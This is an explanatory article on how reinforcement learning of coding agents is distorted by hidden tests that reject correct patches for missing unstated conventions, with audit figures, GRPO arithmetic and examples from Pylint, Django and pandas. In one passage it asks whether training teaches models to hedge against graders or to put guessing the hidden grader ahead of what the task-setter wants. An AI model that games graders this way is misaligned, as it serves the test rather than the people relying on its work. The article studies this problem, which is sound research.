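# What reinforcement learning teaches when graders reject correct solutions for missing unstated conventions

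## How can a grader reject correct work?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. AI developers now use it widely on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, for tasks where a second program, the grader, can check the result. On coding tasks the grader is usually a set of software tests. It sometimes gives no credit to work that does everything the task described, because the work lacks a detail that the task never mentioned.

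### The training loop

A language model draws each piece of its text at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Training makes use of this variation. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup. Each training step used a new draw of 16 coding tasks, and a model named Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task eight times. The model worked as an agent, taking up to 80 actions per attempt to open files, edit them and run commands, and finished with a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader gave the patch a reward of 1 if all the tests passed and 0 otherwise.

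The eight attempts at one task form a group. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then updates the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The next step uses new tasks. One run had 80 steps, or 10,240 attempts in total.

The reward carries very little information. A patch that repairs the fault but gives a function a name the grader doesn't expect scores 0, the same as an empty patch. The update also applies to the attempt as a whole, so a reward of 1 doesn't show whether the logic or the wording of an error message earned it. And because the algorithm compares attempts only within a group, it has no basis for favoring any of them when all eight get the same reward.

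### Where the tests come from

Training takes hundreds or thousands of tasks, so researchers collect them from GitHub, where programmers keep and discuss their code, instead of writing them by hand. A user of a project reports a bug or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A contributor then proposes a change, called a pull request, which often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve.

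Later benchmarks for coding models have followed the approach of *SWE-bench* (2023), by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files. They then ran the code. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), at least one test must fail before the change and pass after it, and the builders discard pull requests that produce installation or runtime errors.

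Each candidate that survives becomes a task. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the contributor's change. The merged change becomes the reference fix, and the model doesn't see the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests, both of which a patch must pass. The first set failed before the reference fix and passed after it, so it checks the repair. The second passed both times, so it checks that the patch has broken nothing else. SWE-bench evaluates finished models, but Zhang and colleagues point out that training collections such as SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench select their tasks by the same check.

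Let *C* be the set of all patches that correctly solve a task, and *A* the set of all patches that its tests accept. A perfect grader would have *A* = *C*. The admission check tries only two patches, the reference fix, which is in both sets, and the empty patch, which is in neither. This shows that the reward can be earned, but not whether the tests judge any other patch correctly. The grader can still reject a correct patch (a false negative, in *C* but not *A*) or accept a wrong one (a false positive, in *A* but not *C*).

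Zhang and colleagues sensibly define a patch as correct if it resolves the problem as the task text describes it and breaks no existing behaviour. This standard depends on what the model could have known, not on the maintainers' eventual preferences.

The reference fix is also about the least revealing patch to check the tests with, because both came from the same pull request. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of a later benchmark, explains that contributors write such tests to validate one specific change, not to define a standard that any implementation could meet. Contributors also settle some details late in the discussion of a change, and those details never reach the issue. OpenAI's 2024 announcement has a clear example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was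 intended. The hidden test requires a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will disappear) with the exact wording that contributors agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the model doesn't see.

False positives arise from the opposite fault, tests that check too little. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The task was to stop a table's default sort order from affecting how database queries group their results. One patch also wrongly removed sort orders that programmers request explicitly, but it passed because the test used only a default order.

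### What the model could have known

A test may fairly check an inferable requirement, which is a detail that the task text omits but the supplied code reveals. For example, people who report bugs do not restate the project's naming rules, but a careful newcomer can learn them from the neighbouring files. Zhang and colleagues do not count checks for such details as grading errors.

An unstated convention is a detail that the grader requires but that neither the task text nor the supplied material reveals. It may be the name of a new function, the exact text of a message, an arbitrary choice between equally good results, or a whole extra piece of behaviour. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of the last kind, a task from the mathematics library SymPy. The pull request behind the task fixed three separate issues with one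 function, and its tests cover all three, but the task text describes only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

A reward can teach a model to read more carefully, which helps it find an inferable requirement but not an unstated convention. It can follow the convention only through luck or prior knowledge of the project. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 using such knowledge on a Django task whose tests need a new parameter, `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from around the right Django version.

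Some task descriptions contradict the tests, which is worse than omitting a requirement. If an issue asked for an error on empty input but the test expected an empty list, a model would lose the reward because it followed the instructions. OpenAI's audit of the later benchmark classifies these misleading prompts separately from underspecified prompts and overly strict tests.

Deciding whether a task leaves a convention unstated or fairly hints at it takes judgement. For one task from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, a user had reported that a conversion function added an unwanted dimension to zero-dimensional arrays. The user had traced the fault to an underlying routine and demonstrated it there on a plain integer. The hidden test runs the conversion function itself on an integer. Zhang and colleagues had two AI systems audit the task, and the systems still disagreed after examining each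 other's evidence. One concluded that the report concerned only arrays, and the other that anyone who had understood the cause would have fixed the integer case too. Both readings seem defensible, so any count of unstated conventions will depend somewhat on how researchers classify such cases.

Correct work can also fail because of a fault in the environment rather than an unstated convention, for instance when a test behaves differently under another operating system or version of Python.

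### Two tasks in detail

The following two tasks are from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after software developers had screened them for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a companion program to the Python code checker Pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes. Python programmers can add type hints to their code, for example to mark that an argument `a` should be text. In the issue *Use Python type hints for UML generation*, a user reported that pyreverse ignored these hints and asked to see something like `a : String` in the diagram. The request describes the output, and the discussion before the fix proposes no design for the code that would produce it.

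The contributor who eventually did the work put the logic for finding hints into reusable functions in a file called `utils.py` and wrote tests for those functions. One of them is `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. Now suppose a model writes the same function, line for line, and calls it something else:

```python
# in pylint/pyreverse/utils.py
def find_type_hint(node):
    ...  # same body as the project's get_annotation
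```

If the rest of the patch uses the new name consistently, pyreverse draws the same diagrams as it does with the reference fix. The patch still gets no reward, because the test file imports `get_annotation`. Python can't find that name and stops with an import error, so none of the tests in the file run, whatever they check. A patch that put the logic directly into the diagram code, with no helper function, would cause the same error.

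OpenAI concedes that some models might guess the name, which is a natural one. But the function must also be in the right file, and it may need to return the right type of value. In a later version of Pylint's *test_utils.py*, the tests call `get_annotation` and compare the `name` attribute of the result with the expected label, so a function with the same name that returned plain text would fail those tests.

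In the Django task, django-16667, the unstated convention is a return value. In *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, Slak reported that a visitor could crash a web page by submitting an absurdly large year to a date form. The form element has separate menus for day, month and year, and its code tries to combine the three into a date. Python raises a `ValueError` for an impossible date such as 31 February and an `OverflowError` for a number too large to handle, but Django caught only the `ValueError`. Slak describes the crash and its cause but does not specify what value the code should return instead.

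The code already had a policy for bad dates, which was to return the submitted numbers joined by hyphens, with a zero for anything missing. The obvious repair extends that policy to the second error:

```python
except (ValueError, OverflowError):
    ...  # the old return line, unchanged
```

The merged version, still in Django's *widgets.py*, keeps the old handler unchanged and adds one for `OverflowError` that returns the fixed text `"0-0-0"`. The hidden test submits month 12, day 1 and a year one larger than `sys.maxsize`, a very large number built into Python, and accepts only `"0-0-0"`. The obvious repair fails because it returns `"9223372036854775808-12-1"`.

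The obvious repair seems correct. It stops the crash, and neither string is a valid date, so the form rejects the input either way. The code that redisplays the menus can't get a usable day, month or year from either string. The two fixes differ in a value passed between parts of the program, and Slak gave no reason in the report to prefer one to the other.

Gerek and colleagues examined patches from fifteen coding systems for this task. Thirteen extended the existing handler, and none of the fifteen passed. They also had a language model write a checklist from the issue and the old code, without showing it the reference fix. Nine of the patches met every item, while the reference fix scored 0.773 out of 1 because it departs from the old code's fallback. A checklist written by a model is weak evidence of correctness, but this one does indicate that the surrounding code suggests a different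 fix from the one that earns the reward. A model that studied the project's conventions carefully would therefore be more likely to fail.

Both tests are reasonable for their own projects. Pylint's maintainers want to know if somebody breaks `get_annotation`, and Django's are entitled to fix a return value and guard it with a test. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about a test that requires a particular message wording. They call it a fair regression test but a wrong reward label, because it separates patches by information that the model never had.

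During training, a grader can repeat the same wrong rejection across many attempts, which raises four questions about the resulting model. Do wrong rejections weaken the training signal, so that the model learns less from the same number of attempts? Does the model drift toward the naming, wording and layout habits of the projects its tasks come from? Does it learn to hedge, for example by defining a function under two names so that one matches the test? And does it get into the habit of guessing what the hidden grader will accept and putting that ahead of what the person who set the task wants?

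## How many tasks contain unstated requirements?

In the most thorough count for a training set, Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 Python tasks, and found false negatives in 1,091 (55%) of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged. Audits of evaluation benchmarks have found lower rates, partly because people had already screened many of those tasks. The figures are not directly comparable because each audit counted something slightly different.

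### The SWE-Gym audit

Before judging any tests, the team removed duplicates, tasks whose software did not run reliably, and tasks whose descriptions were empty or misleading. Two AI systems, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, then examined the rest.

Each system went through the tests one assertion at a time and judged whether each assertion might reject a correct patch. An assertion is a single check, such as a line that compares a function's result with an expected value. The systems had access to the issue, the reference fix and the related code, but not to how often any model had solved the task, so a low pass rate could not influence their judgments. The team cleared a task if neither system flagged any of its assertions.

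For a flagged assertion, each system wrote a witness, a patch that follows the task description but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail. It then ran the hidden tests on that patch. One task comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. A user had reported that removing a nonexistent permission raised no error, whereas Amazon's service raises a `ResourceNotFoundException`. Both systems wrote patches that raise this exception with their own messages. Both patches failed the test because it also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource."

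The team recorded a false negative only if the tests rejected a witness that its author considered a reasonable reading of the task. On 374 tasks, the two systems also reviewed each other's witnesses and debated the case, mostly because their ratings had been conflicting or unsure. The debates cleared 171 of these tasks.

Running the tests proves that they reject a particular patch, but a language model still judges whether the patch deserved to pass. The witnesses look sound in other respects, since 98.3% of them passed every test of existing behaviour and 92.1% passed every repair test that contained no flagged assertion. The audit also seems to miss little. The team sent 79 randomly chosen cleared tasks through the full procedure and found only two more false negatives, one of which the systems disagreed about.

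In about half of the flawed tasks, the tests check something not requested in the issue, as in the SymPy task. In roughly 20% each, the tests depend on an unstated interface (such as Pylint's `get_annotation`), demand one particular string, or enforce an arbitrary design choice. These shares overlap because some tasks have more than one cause.

### Which tasks have the flaw

Flawed tests are much more common among tasks that models fail. For their experiments training Qwen3.5-9B, Zhang and colleagues drew 512 of the original tasks, leaving out any that the model had solved in all eight of its attempts. Of the 77 tasks that the model had never solved, 57 (74%) had a test that rejects correct work, compared with 85 (20%) of the 435 that it had solved at least once.

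The contrast remains among tasks with a single repair test, at 62% against 12%, so it can't be explained only by harder tasks having more tests and therefore more chances for one to be too strict. It also appears in labels from a different study, *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026), in which two human annotators marked every SWE-Gym task whose pull request did not match its issue. By those labels, the shares are 61% and 21%.

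This concentration helps explain the high overall rate, because the model had never solved 54% of the tasks in the pool the team sampled. A developer who drops never-solved tasks will therefore see a much lower rate in the remaining collection, though the dropped tasks contribute almost nothing to training.

Whether a task counts as "never solved" depends partly on the model's budget and number of attempts. The team gave Qwen3.5-9B 16 more attempts at each never-solved task, with a larger budget. Of the tasks it still couldn't solve, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those it now solved at least once.

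### How reliable the 55% is

The two systems agreed well on which tasks to flag, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Both upheld 963 of the 1,091 verdicts, and only one system upheld the other 128. Counting only the verdicts that both upheld lowers the figure from 55% to 48%.

In a small human check, two of the paper's authors reviewed 45 flagged assertions and 30 controls from cleared tasks without knowing the audit's verdicts. They judged whether the issue or the code settled what each assertion checks. Both considered the detail unsettled for 33 of the 45 flagged assertions, including all 8 from tasks the model never solved and 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. One author considered it unsettled for 3 of the controls, and the other for 1.

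So the verdicts on never-solved tasks are more reliable than those on sometimes-solved tasks. If about a third of the verdicts on sometimes-solved tasks are wrong, the 20% falls to roughly 13%. Counting only the verdicts that both systems upheld gives the same share. But 37 assertions are too few for a precise correction.

Repairing the tasks gives more direct evidence. The team added the missing requirement to each issue's text and measured the model's pass rate again. On 154 repaired tasks, the model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task, while its average on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. On the moto task, it went from zero passes to seven once the description included the error message. Some repairs probably helped in other ways too. In a task from the data-versioning tool DVC, the added sentence had to name the function that the test calls, which also told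 the model where the fix belonged. Still, the gains suggest that missing information was the obstacle in many of these tasks. The true share of SWE-Gym tasks with unstated requirements is probably a little below 55%.

### OpenAI's two benchmark audits

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, in 18.8% they checked behaviour missing from the task description, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

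The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and one reason a strong model fails is that the tests reject correct work. The flawed tasks number 82, or about 16% of the full 500. The true share is at least that high, because the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit surely include some flawed ones. A model can pass an unfair test if it guesses or remembers the right detail, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only`.

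OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026 it also published an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. They identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five software engineers judged each task, and the total was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

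These figures also include tasks whose tests check too little. That was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents gave it to 4.1%. Without these tasks, the two counts are roughly 25% and 23%, so the methods agree more closely on how many tasks have tests or descriptions that penalise correct work than they do in the headline figures. The count may still be low, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

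OpenAI's main example is a task about turning table-of-contents entries into Markdown, a simple text format. The task text prescribes the exact spacing and shows one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden test requires two:

```
task text:    " | Chapter 1 | 1"
hidden test:  "  | Chapter 1 | 1"
```

A model that copies the format exactly as instructed fails the task because of this single character. Zhang and colleagues removed misleading descriptions at the start of their audit, so their 55% should contain few such cases.

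*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) has since revised the public set to 642 tasks, of which the best agents solve up to 99.4%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best models had solved 80.3% of the original 731 tasks. Newer models account for some of the difference, but 99.4% would be hard to reach if a quarter of the tasks still penalised correct work.

### Detecting strict tests automatically

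OpenAI's reviews were expensive, and one of them covered only tasks that a model often failed. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried a cheaper method that could cover whole benchmarks. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol only the task text and the tests. Each model judged whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might write if they knew the project but had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. It answered on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 meant that some reasonable fix would fail. Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as overspecified if both models gave it at least a 3.

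The researchers first tried the method on 206 tasks for which earlier human audits and agents' results indicated whether the tests were overly strict. The two models together flagged 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and 4% of those known to be fine. The models then flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

The Verified figure is consistent with the minimum of 16% from OpenAI's audit. The Pro figure looks close to the engineers' 34.1%, but the engineers' count includes tests that check too little, so Aggarwal and Hu found a considerably higher rate of overly strict tests than OpenAI did. They had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound, so their false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown.

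To check whether the flags mattered in practice, the researchers re-graded patches from the 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the tests to loosen requirements that the task text left open. The new tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the reference fix. Of the 2,186 patches on flagged tasks that had failed only the repair tests, 61% passed the loosened tests.

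Any weaker test will let more patches through, so the model also loosened tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. The gap suggests that many flags are right, but 61% is an upper bound on the share of wrongly rejected patches, since a patch may be wrong in the part that the looser test no longer checks. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, which weakens the check somewhat.

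### What the judges disagree about

Kappa between the two models was 0.82 on the tasks with known answers, which are mostly clear cases, but 0.61 on all of SWE-bench Verified and 0.62 on Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol judged tests more strictly and, on its own, flagged 18% of the known-fine tasks, while Claude flagged 4%.

Judges disagree partly about whether a detail is an inferable requirement. The judges in this study couldn't see the project's code, so they couldn't check whether neighbouring files settled a name or a format. When Aggarwal and Hu added the reference fix to the material for 138 tasks, kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.87. The systems in the SWE-Gym audit saw both the fix and the related code. But judges with the same evidence can still disagree about how much a bug report covers, as they did with the MONAI task.

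Another is whether it matters that a test rejects a reasonable alternative if hardly anybody writes it. The four known-fine tasks that both judges flagged do contain arbitrary requirements, such as a fixed order for a list without duplicates, or the shape of an array. But nearly all the top submissions passed them, presumably because the test expects the choice that most programmers would make. The instructions told the judges to flag such tasks anyway, so a broken task can still be solvable. By OpenAI's figures, models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro while at least 27.4% of it was broken, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks.

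For training, how often a test rejects correct attempts matters more than whether it could reject one. None of these rates measures that directly, because a task with an arbitrary but natural requirement counts the same as one whose tests reject nearly every correct patch.

### From benchmarks to training sets

The PAIChecker study allows the most direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues used the same categories for both kinds of collection. They found a mismatch between issue and pull request in 44.3% of SWE-Gym's tasks and 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified's. Tests that require an exact text or value missing from the issue occurred in 15.9% of SWE-Gym's tasks and in one of the 500 Verified tasks. Some categories are unrelated to unstated requirements, such as faulty pull requests, which made up about 6% of each set. Most of the difference between the two sets is in the faults that OpenAI's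 human screening was meant to remove.

The Verified count is probably too low, however. The one case counted is an error message in the astronomy library Astropy, but the `"0-0-0"` that the Django test requires seems to fit the same definition. Wang and colleagues also treated a description as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for more information, which excludes many omissions that a maintainer wouldn't notice.

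The rate of unstated requirements in a screened benchmark is best read as a minimum for an unscreened training collection built the same way. We can't estimate the collection's rate from it, because the gap between the two depends on how thorough the screening was. SWE-Bench Pro is an even poorer guide, because people added explicit requirements to its task descriptions, and most training collections lack such additions.

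OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published how many of their own training tasks contain unstated requirements. OpenAI's audits cover benchmarks for finished models. Alibaba's Qwen Team comes closer in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). It used an AI judge to search its SWE-Universe collection for tasks with unclear instructions or tests that don't match them, and showed the share of good tasks in a chart. The judge found unclear instructions more easily than mismatched tests. At the judge's best setting, people had also accepted about 76% of the tasks whose tests it accepted.

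The closest thing to an answer comes from *Arctic-SWE*, in which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the data company Snowflake checked 17,861 tasks from three public collections before training their own models on a selection of them. They gave an AI agent based on Qwen3.8-27B the reference fix and the tests, and had it write different but correct patches. If the training grader gave such a patch no reward, the agent labelled the task as over-restrictive. In one case, the help text of a Microsoft Azure program lacked an option. A patch that adds the option to the printed text fixes the problem but gets no reward, because the test requires `usage()` to return the text.

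Where the tests demanded reasonable behaviour that the issue omitted, the agent rewrote the issue instead of rejecting the task. The two outcomes together approximate the share of tasks with unstated requirements:

| Collection | Tasks checked | Over-restrictive tests | Issue rewritten | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 8.0% | 9.4% | 17.4% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 23.1% | 8.9% | 32.0% |
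| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 18.1% | 4.8% | 22.8% |
| All three | 17,861 | 17.6% | 6.9% | 24.5% |

How a collection is built seems to matter. For Scale-SWE, an AI agent wrote each description from the tests, so the description should mention whatever the tests check. Scale-SWE needed the fewest rewrites, but nearly a fifth of its tasks still had over-restrictive tests.

The combined 24.5% is less than half of the SWE-Gym rate, and different methods probably explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues gave each task a single verdict and put 30% of the tasks in a separate category for tests that accept wrong patches, so a task with both faults could be left out of the over-restrictive count. They also relied on one fairly small model to find a correct patch that fails, while in the SWE-Gym audit a flag from either of two stronger systems was enough to trigger a closer look. Nobody has run both procedures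 on the same tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from differences between the collections.

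## What does a wrong rejection do to a training update?

The effect depends on how the tests graded the other attempts in the group. If the tests reject all eight attempts at a task, the model learns nothing from that task, even if every attempt was correct. If the tests accept some and reject others, the update makes the rejected ones less likely, including any correct patch that missed an unstated convention.

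### From rewards to updates

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO as a cheaper form of an older algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). Both algorithms need a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on a task, because a reward of 1 means little on a task that the model always solves. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to supply the baseline. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. The advantage of an attempt is then:

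```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards in the group spread around their average.

Suppose all eight attempts at a task fix the bug, but the hidden test also requires a particular warning text that the issue never gives. Two attempts happen to use that text. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the two matching attempts get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73. The other six get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, so the update makes six correct solutions less likely.

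Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, including the steps in which the model opened files and diagnosed the fault, but much of this cancels out. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for pass/fail rewards the update from one group is exactly:

```
update = standard deviation × (mean score of rewarded attempts
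                               − mean score of unrewarded attempts)
```

The score of an attempt is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that attempt more likely. When the scores of accepted and rejected attempts are subtracted, anything the two groups have in common cancels out. In the example, all eight attempts contain a working repair, so the difference consists mainly of the warning text, plus incidental details such as an extra file that both accepted attempts happened to open.

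The standard deviation in front sets the strength of the update. For a group of eight:

| Attempts rewarded | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not | Strength, GRPO | Strength, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

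The last column is for a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which drops the division by the standard deviation because that division gives extra weight to tasks that nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails. Zhang and colleagues trained with this variant, so in their runs two lucky attempts out of eight would get +0.75 and the other six −0.25. A group with one rewarded attempt has 66% of the strength of an evenly split group under plain GRPO, but 44% under the variant, so a single lucky guess would probably have a stronger effect under plain GRPO than in the runs described below.

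When all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the update is zero too. Bay and Yearick call this a silent group. A group in which all eight attempts pass is also silent. If each attempt earns the reward with probability *p*, a group of eight is silent with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That probability is below 1% when the model succeeds half the time and 66% when it succeeds one time in twenty. Every other group contributes a gradient to the update.

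### A toy model of the two pushes

In a group that produces a gradient, the grader's rewards can push the model toward both correct code and the convention. A toy model, which is only an illustration and not a published result, helps compare the two pushes.

Let an attempt be correct with probability *c*, and let it match the convention with probability *m*, independently of whether it is correct. It earns the reward only if it does both, so the expected reward is *cm*. Now give each probability its own adjustable parameter, a logit, with *c* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and *m* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵇ). Training moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the expected reward:

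```
push toward correctness    = d(cm)/da = m · c(1 − c)
push toward the convention = d(cm)/db = c · m(1 − m)

convention push / correctness push = (1 − m) / (1 − c)
```

With *c* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.5, the push toward correctness is 0.045 and the push toward the convention is 0.225, five times as large.

The update reinforces whatever distinguishes accepted attempts from rejected ones. At these values, the grader accepts 45% of attempts, all of which are correct and match the convention. Of the rejected attempts, 82% are also correct, but only 9% match the convention. The two groups therefore differ much more in whether they match the convention than in correctness. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales both pushes equally, so it doesn't change their ratio.

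With *m* fixed at 0.5, the balance shifts as the model becomes more capable:

| Share of attempts that are correct (*c*) | Push toward correctness | Push toward the convention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.105 | 0.175 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.225 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.248 | 50 |

A weak model fails mostly because its code is wrong, so the reward still teaches it mainly to write better code. A strong model rarely writes wrong code, so most of its failures on such a task come from missing the convention. The convention decides the outcome only when the code is correct, which happens more often as the model improves, so a better model spends more of its learning on the convention. That share should grow during a run, because training raises *c*. Once the model matches the convention more reliably than it writes correct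 code (*m* exceeds *c*), the larger push is toward correctness again.

The flawed test also weakens the push toward correctness. If the grader ignored the convention, the push would be *c*(1 − *c*), or 0.09 at *c* = 0.9. The flawed test multiplies this by *m*, which halves it in the example.

A real model doesn't have one parameter for correctness and another for wording. An update that favours one sentence may change other things as well, and the rewarded attempts differ from the rest in many ways. It is also doubtful that correctness and matching the convention are independent. If correct attempts match the convention more or less often than wrong ones, the formula still works with *m* as the match rate among correct attempts, provided training can change *m* and the rate of correct attempts separately. The formula fails when a single habit changes both.

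The Django date task, where studying the existing code makes failure more likely, shows how that can happen. If careful reading raises *c* from 0.90 to 0.95 but lowers *m* from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected reward falls from 0.45 to 0.38, and training discourages careful reading. The SymPy task may have the opposite effect. Its text describes one problem but its tests cover three, and a model that examined the whole function would be more likely to find the other two. Training the model to meet the unstated requirement would then also encourage it to be thorough.

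The toy model also assumes that the grader never accepts a wrong patch. In practice, tests accept some wrong patches, which further weakens the push toward correctness.

### What the SWE-Gym runs recorded

Zhang and colleagues kept the rewards from three training runs on the 512 original tasks they had drawn from SWE-Gym. Of the 3,840 groups in these runs, 2,365 (61.6%) produced a gradient. All eight attempts failed in 20.7% of the groups and passed in the remaining 17.7%.

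The 57 never-solved tasks whose tests reject correct work received 11.1% of all groups, roughly 3,400 attempts, but only 21 of their groups carried gradient, which is 0.9% of the total. The average reward on these tasks stayed at 0.8% during training, compared with 7.6% on the never-solved tasks in a separate training set that had passed the audit. The audit didn't consider pass rates, so this difference is good evidence that many of the 57 tasks were close to impossible and not merely hard.

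Flawed tasks accounted for 68.8% of the groups in which no attempt earned the reward. The tests for those tasks could have rejected correct attempts, but the figure doesn't show that the attempts in those groups were correct.

Liu and colleagues found signs of the same waste in their Arctic-SWE training. They compared a curated set of 7,500 tasks with an equally large set of tasks that their audit had rejected, and retired a task as mastered once all eight attempts in a group passed. By step 250, the model had mastered 35.3% of the curated tasks and 23.8% of the rejected ones. They suggest that the model kept attempting tasks it could probably never master. The rejected set had several kinds of defects, including tests that check too little, but weak tests should make a task easier to master. This single comparison supports the pattern in SWE-Gym but doesn't show how much of the gap came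 from unstated requirements.

The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved had a very different effect. These 85 tasks made up 16.6% of the set, and about 72% of their groups carried gradient, compared with 61.6% overall. They supplied 461 gradient-carrying groups, or 19.5% of the total, but that share falls to 12.2% if we count only the verdicts that both AI systems upheld. Human reviewers agreed with the audit less often on sometimes-solved tasks, so the lower figure deserves some weight.

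A group on a flawed task doesn't necessarily mislead the model, because the tests may have rejected only patches that were wrong. To see how often the flagged assertions alone caused a rejection, Zhang and colleagues disabled them and reran the tests on the patches that had received no reward. They could do this only for the two of the three runs that had kept results for individual tests.

The clearest results come from 20 tasks that the model solved only some of the time and on which the team could disable every flagged assertion. The weakened tests still accepted the reference fix and rejected an empty patch. Of the 515 patches that had received no reward, 153 (30%) now passed. In 26 of the 49 groups that contributed a gradient, the update had therefore lowered the probability of at least one patch that failed only the flagged checks.

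All attempts had failed in 36 groups on these tasks. Under the weakened tests, 16 of those groups contained a patch that passed, so they would usually have contributed to the gradient instead of adding nothing.

The 30% could be too high because, as with the loosened benchmark tests, some of these patches may be wrong in a part that the disabled assertion used to check. It could also be too low, because the team could not disable 104 of the 221 flagged assertions in the 142 flawed tasks. Across all of those tasks, 19.5% of the patches with no reward passed the weakened tests, which Zhang and colleagues consider a lower bound because of the assertions they could not disable.

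The 20 tasks are also not a random sample, since the team chose them because their assertions were easy to isolate. If the rate of 26 in 49 held for all 461 groups, about a tenth of all gradient-carrying groups would have contained at least one probable wrong rejection. This rough figure suggests that the problem affects a noticeable minority of the updates.

### Two tasks from the training logs

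The task pandas-53409 concerns `read_json`, a function in the Python data library pandas that accepted either a file or a string of literal JSON. The goal is to deprecate literal strings in favour of a wrapper called `StringIO`, but the issue doesn't specify the warning's text. The hidden test requires the project's own text, which ends "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object."

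In one training group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the project's sentence and earned the reward, four failed only the test of the wording, and two had other failures. The team's variant of GRPO gave the two matching attempts +0.75 and the other six −0.25, as in the worked example. A patch with a sensible warning in different words thus received the same penalty as a patch with other failures. The model may have remembered the project's sentence, since published versions of pandas contain it.

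Zhang and colleagues conclude that the advantage favoured copying the project's text over fixing the issue. The toy model supports this for the group they show. If the four attempts with different wording were otherwise correct, *c* was 6/8 and *m* was 2/6, so the push toward the convention was about 2.7 times the push toward correctness.

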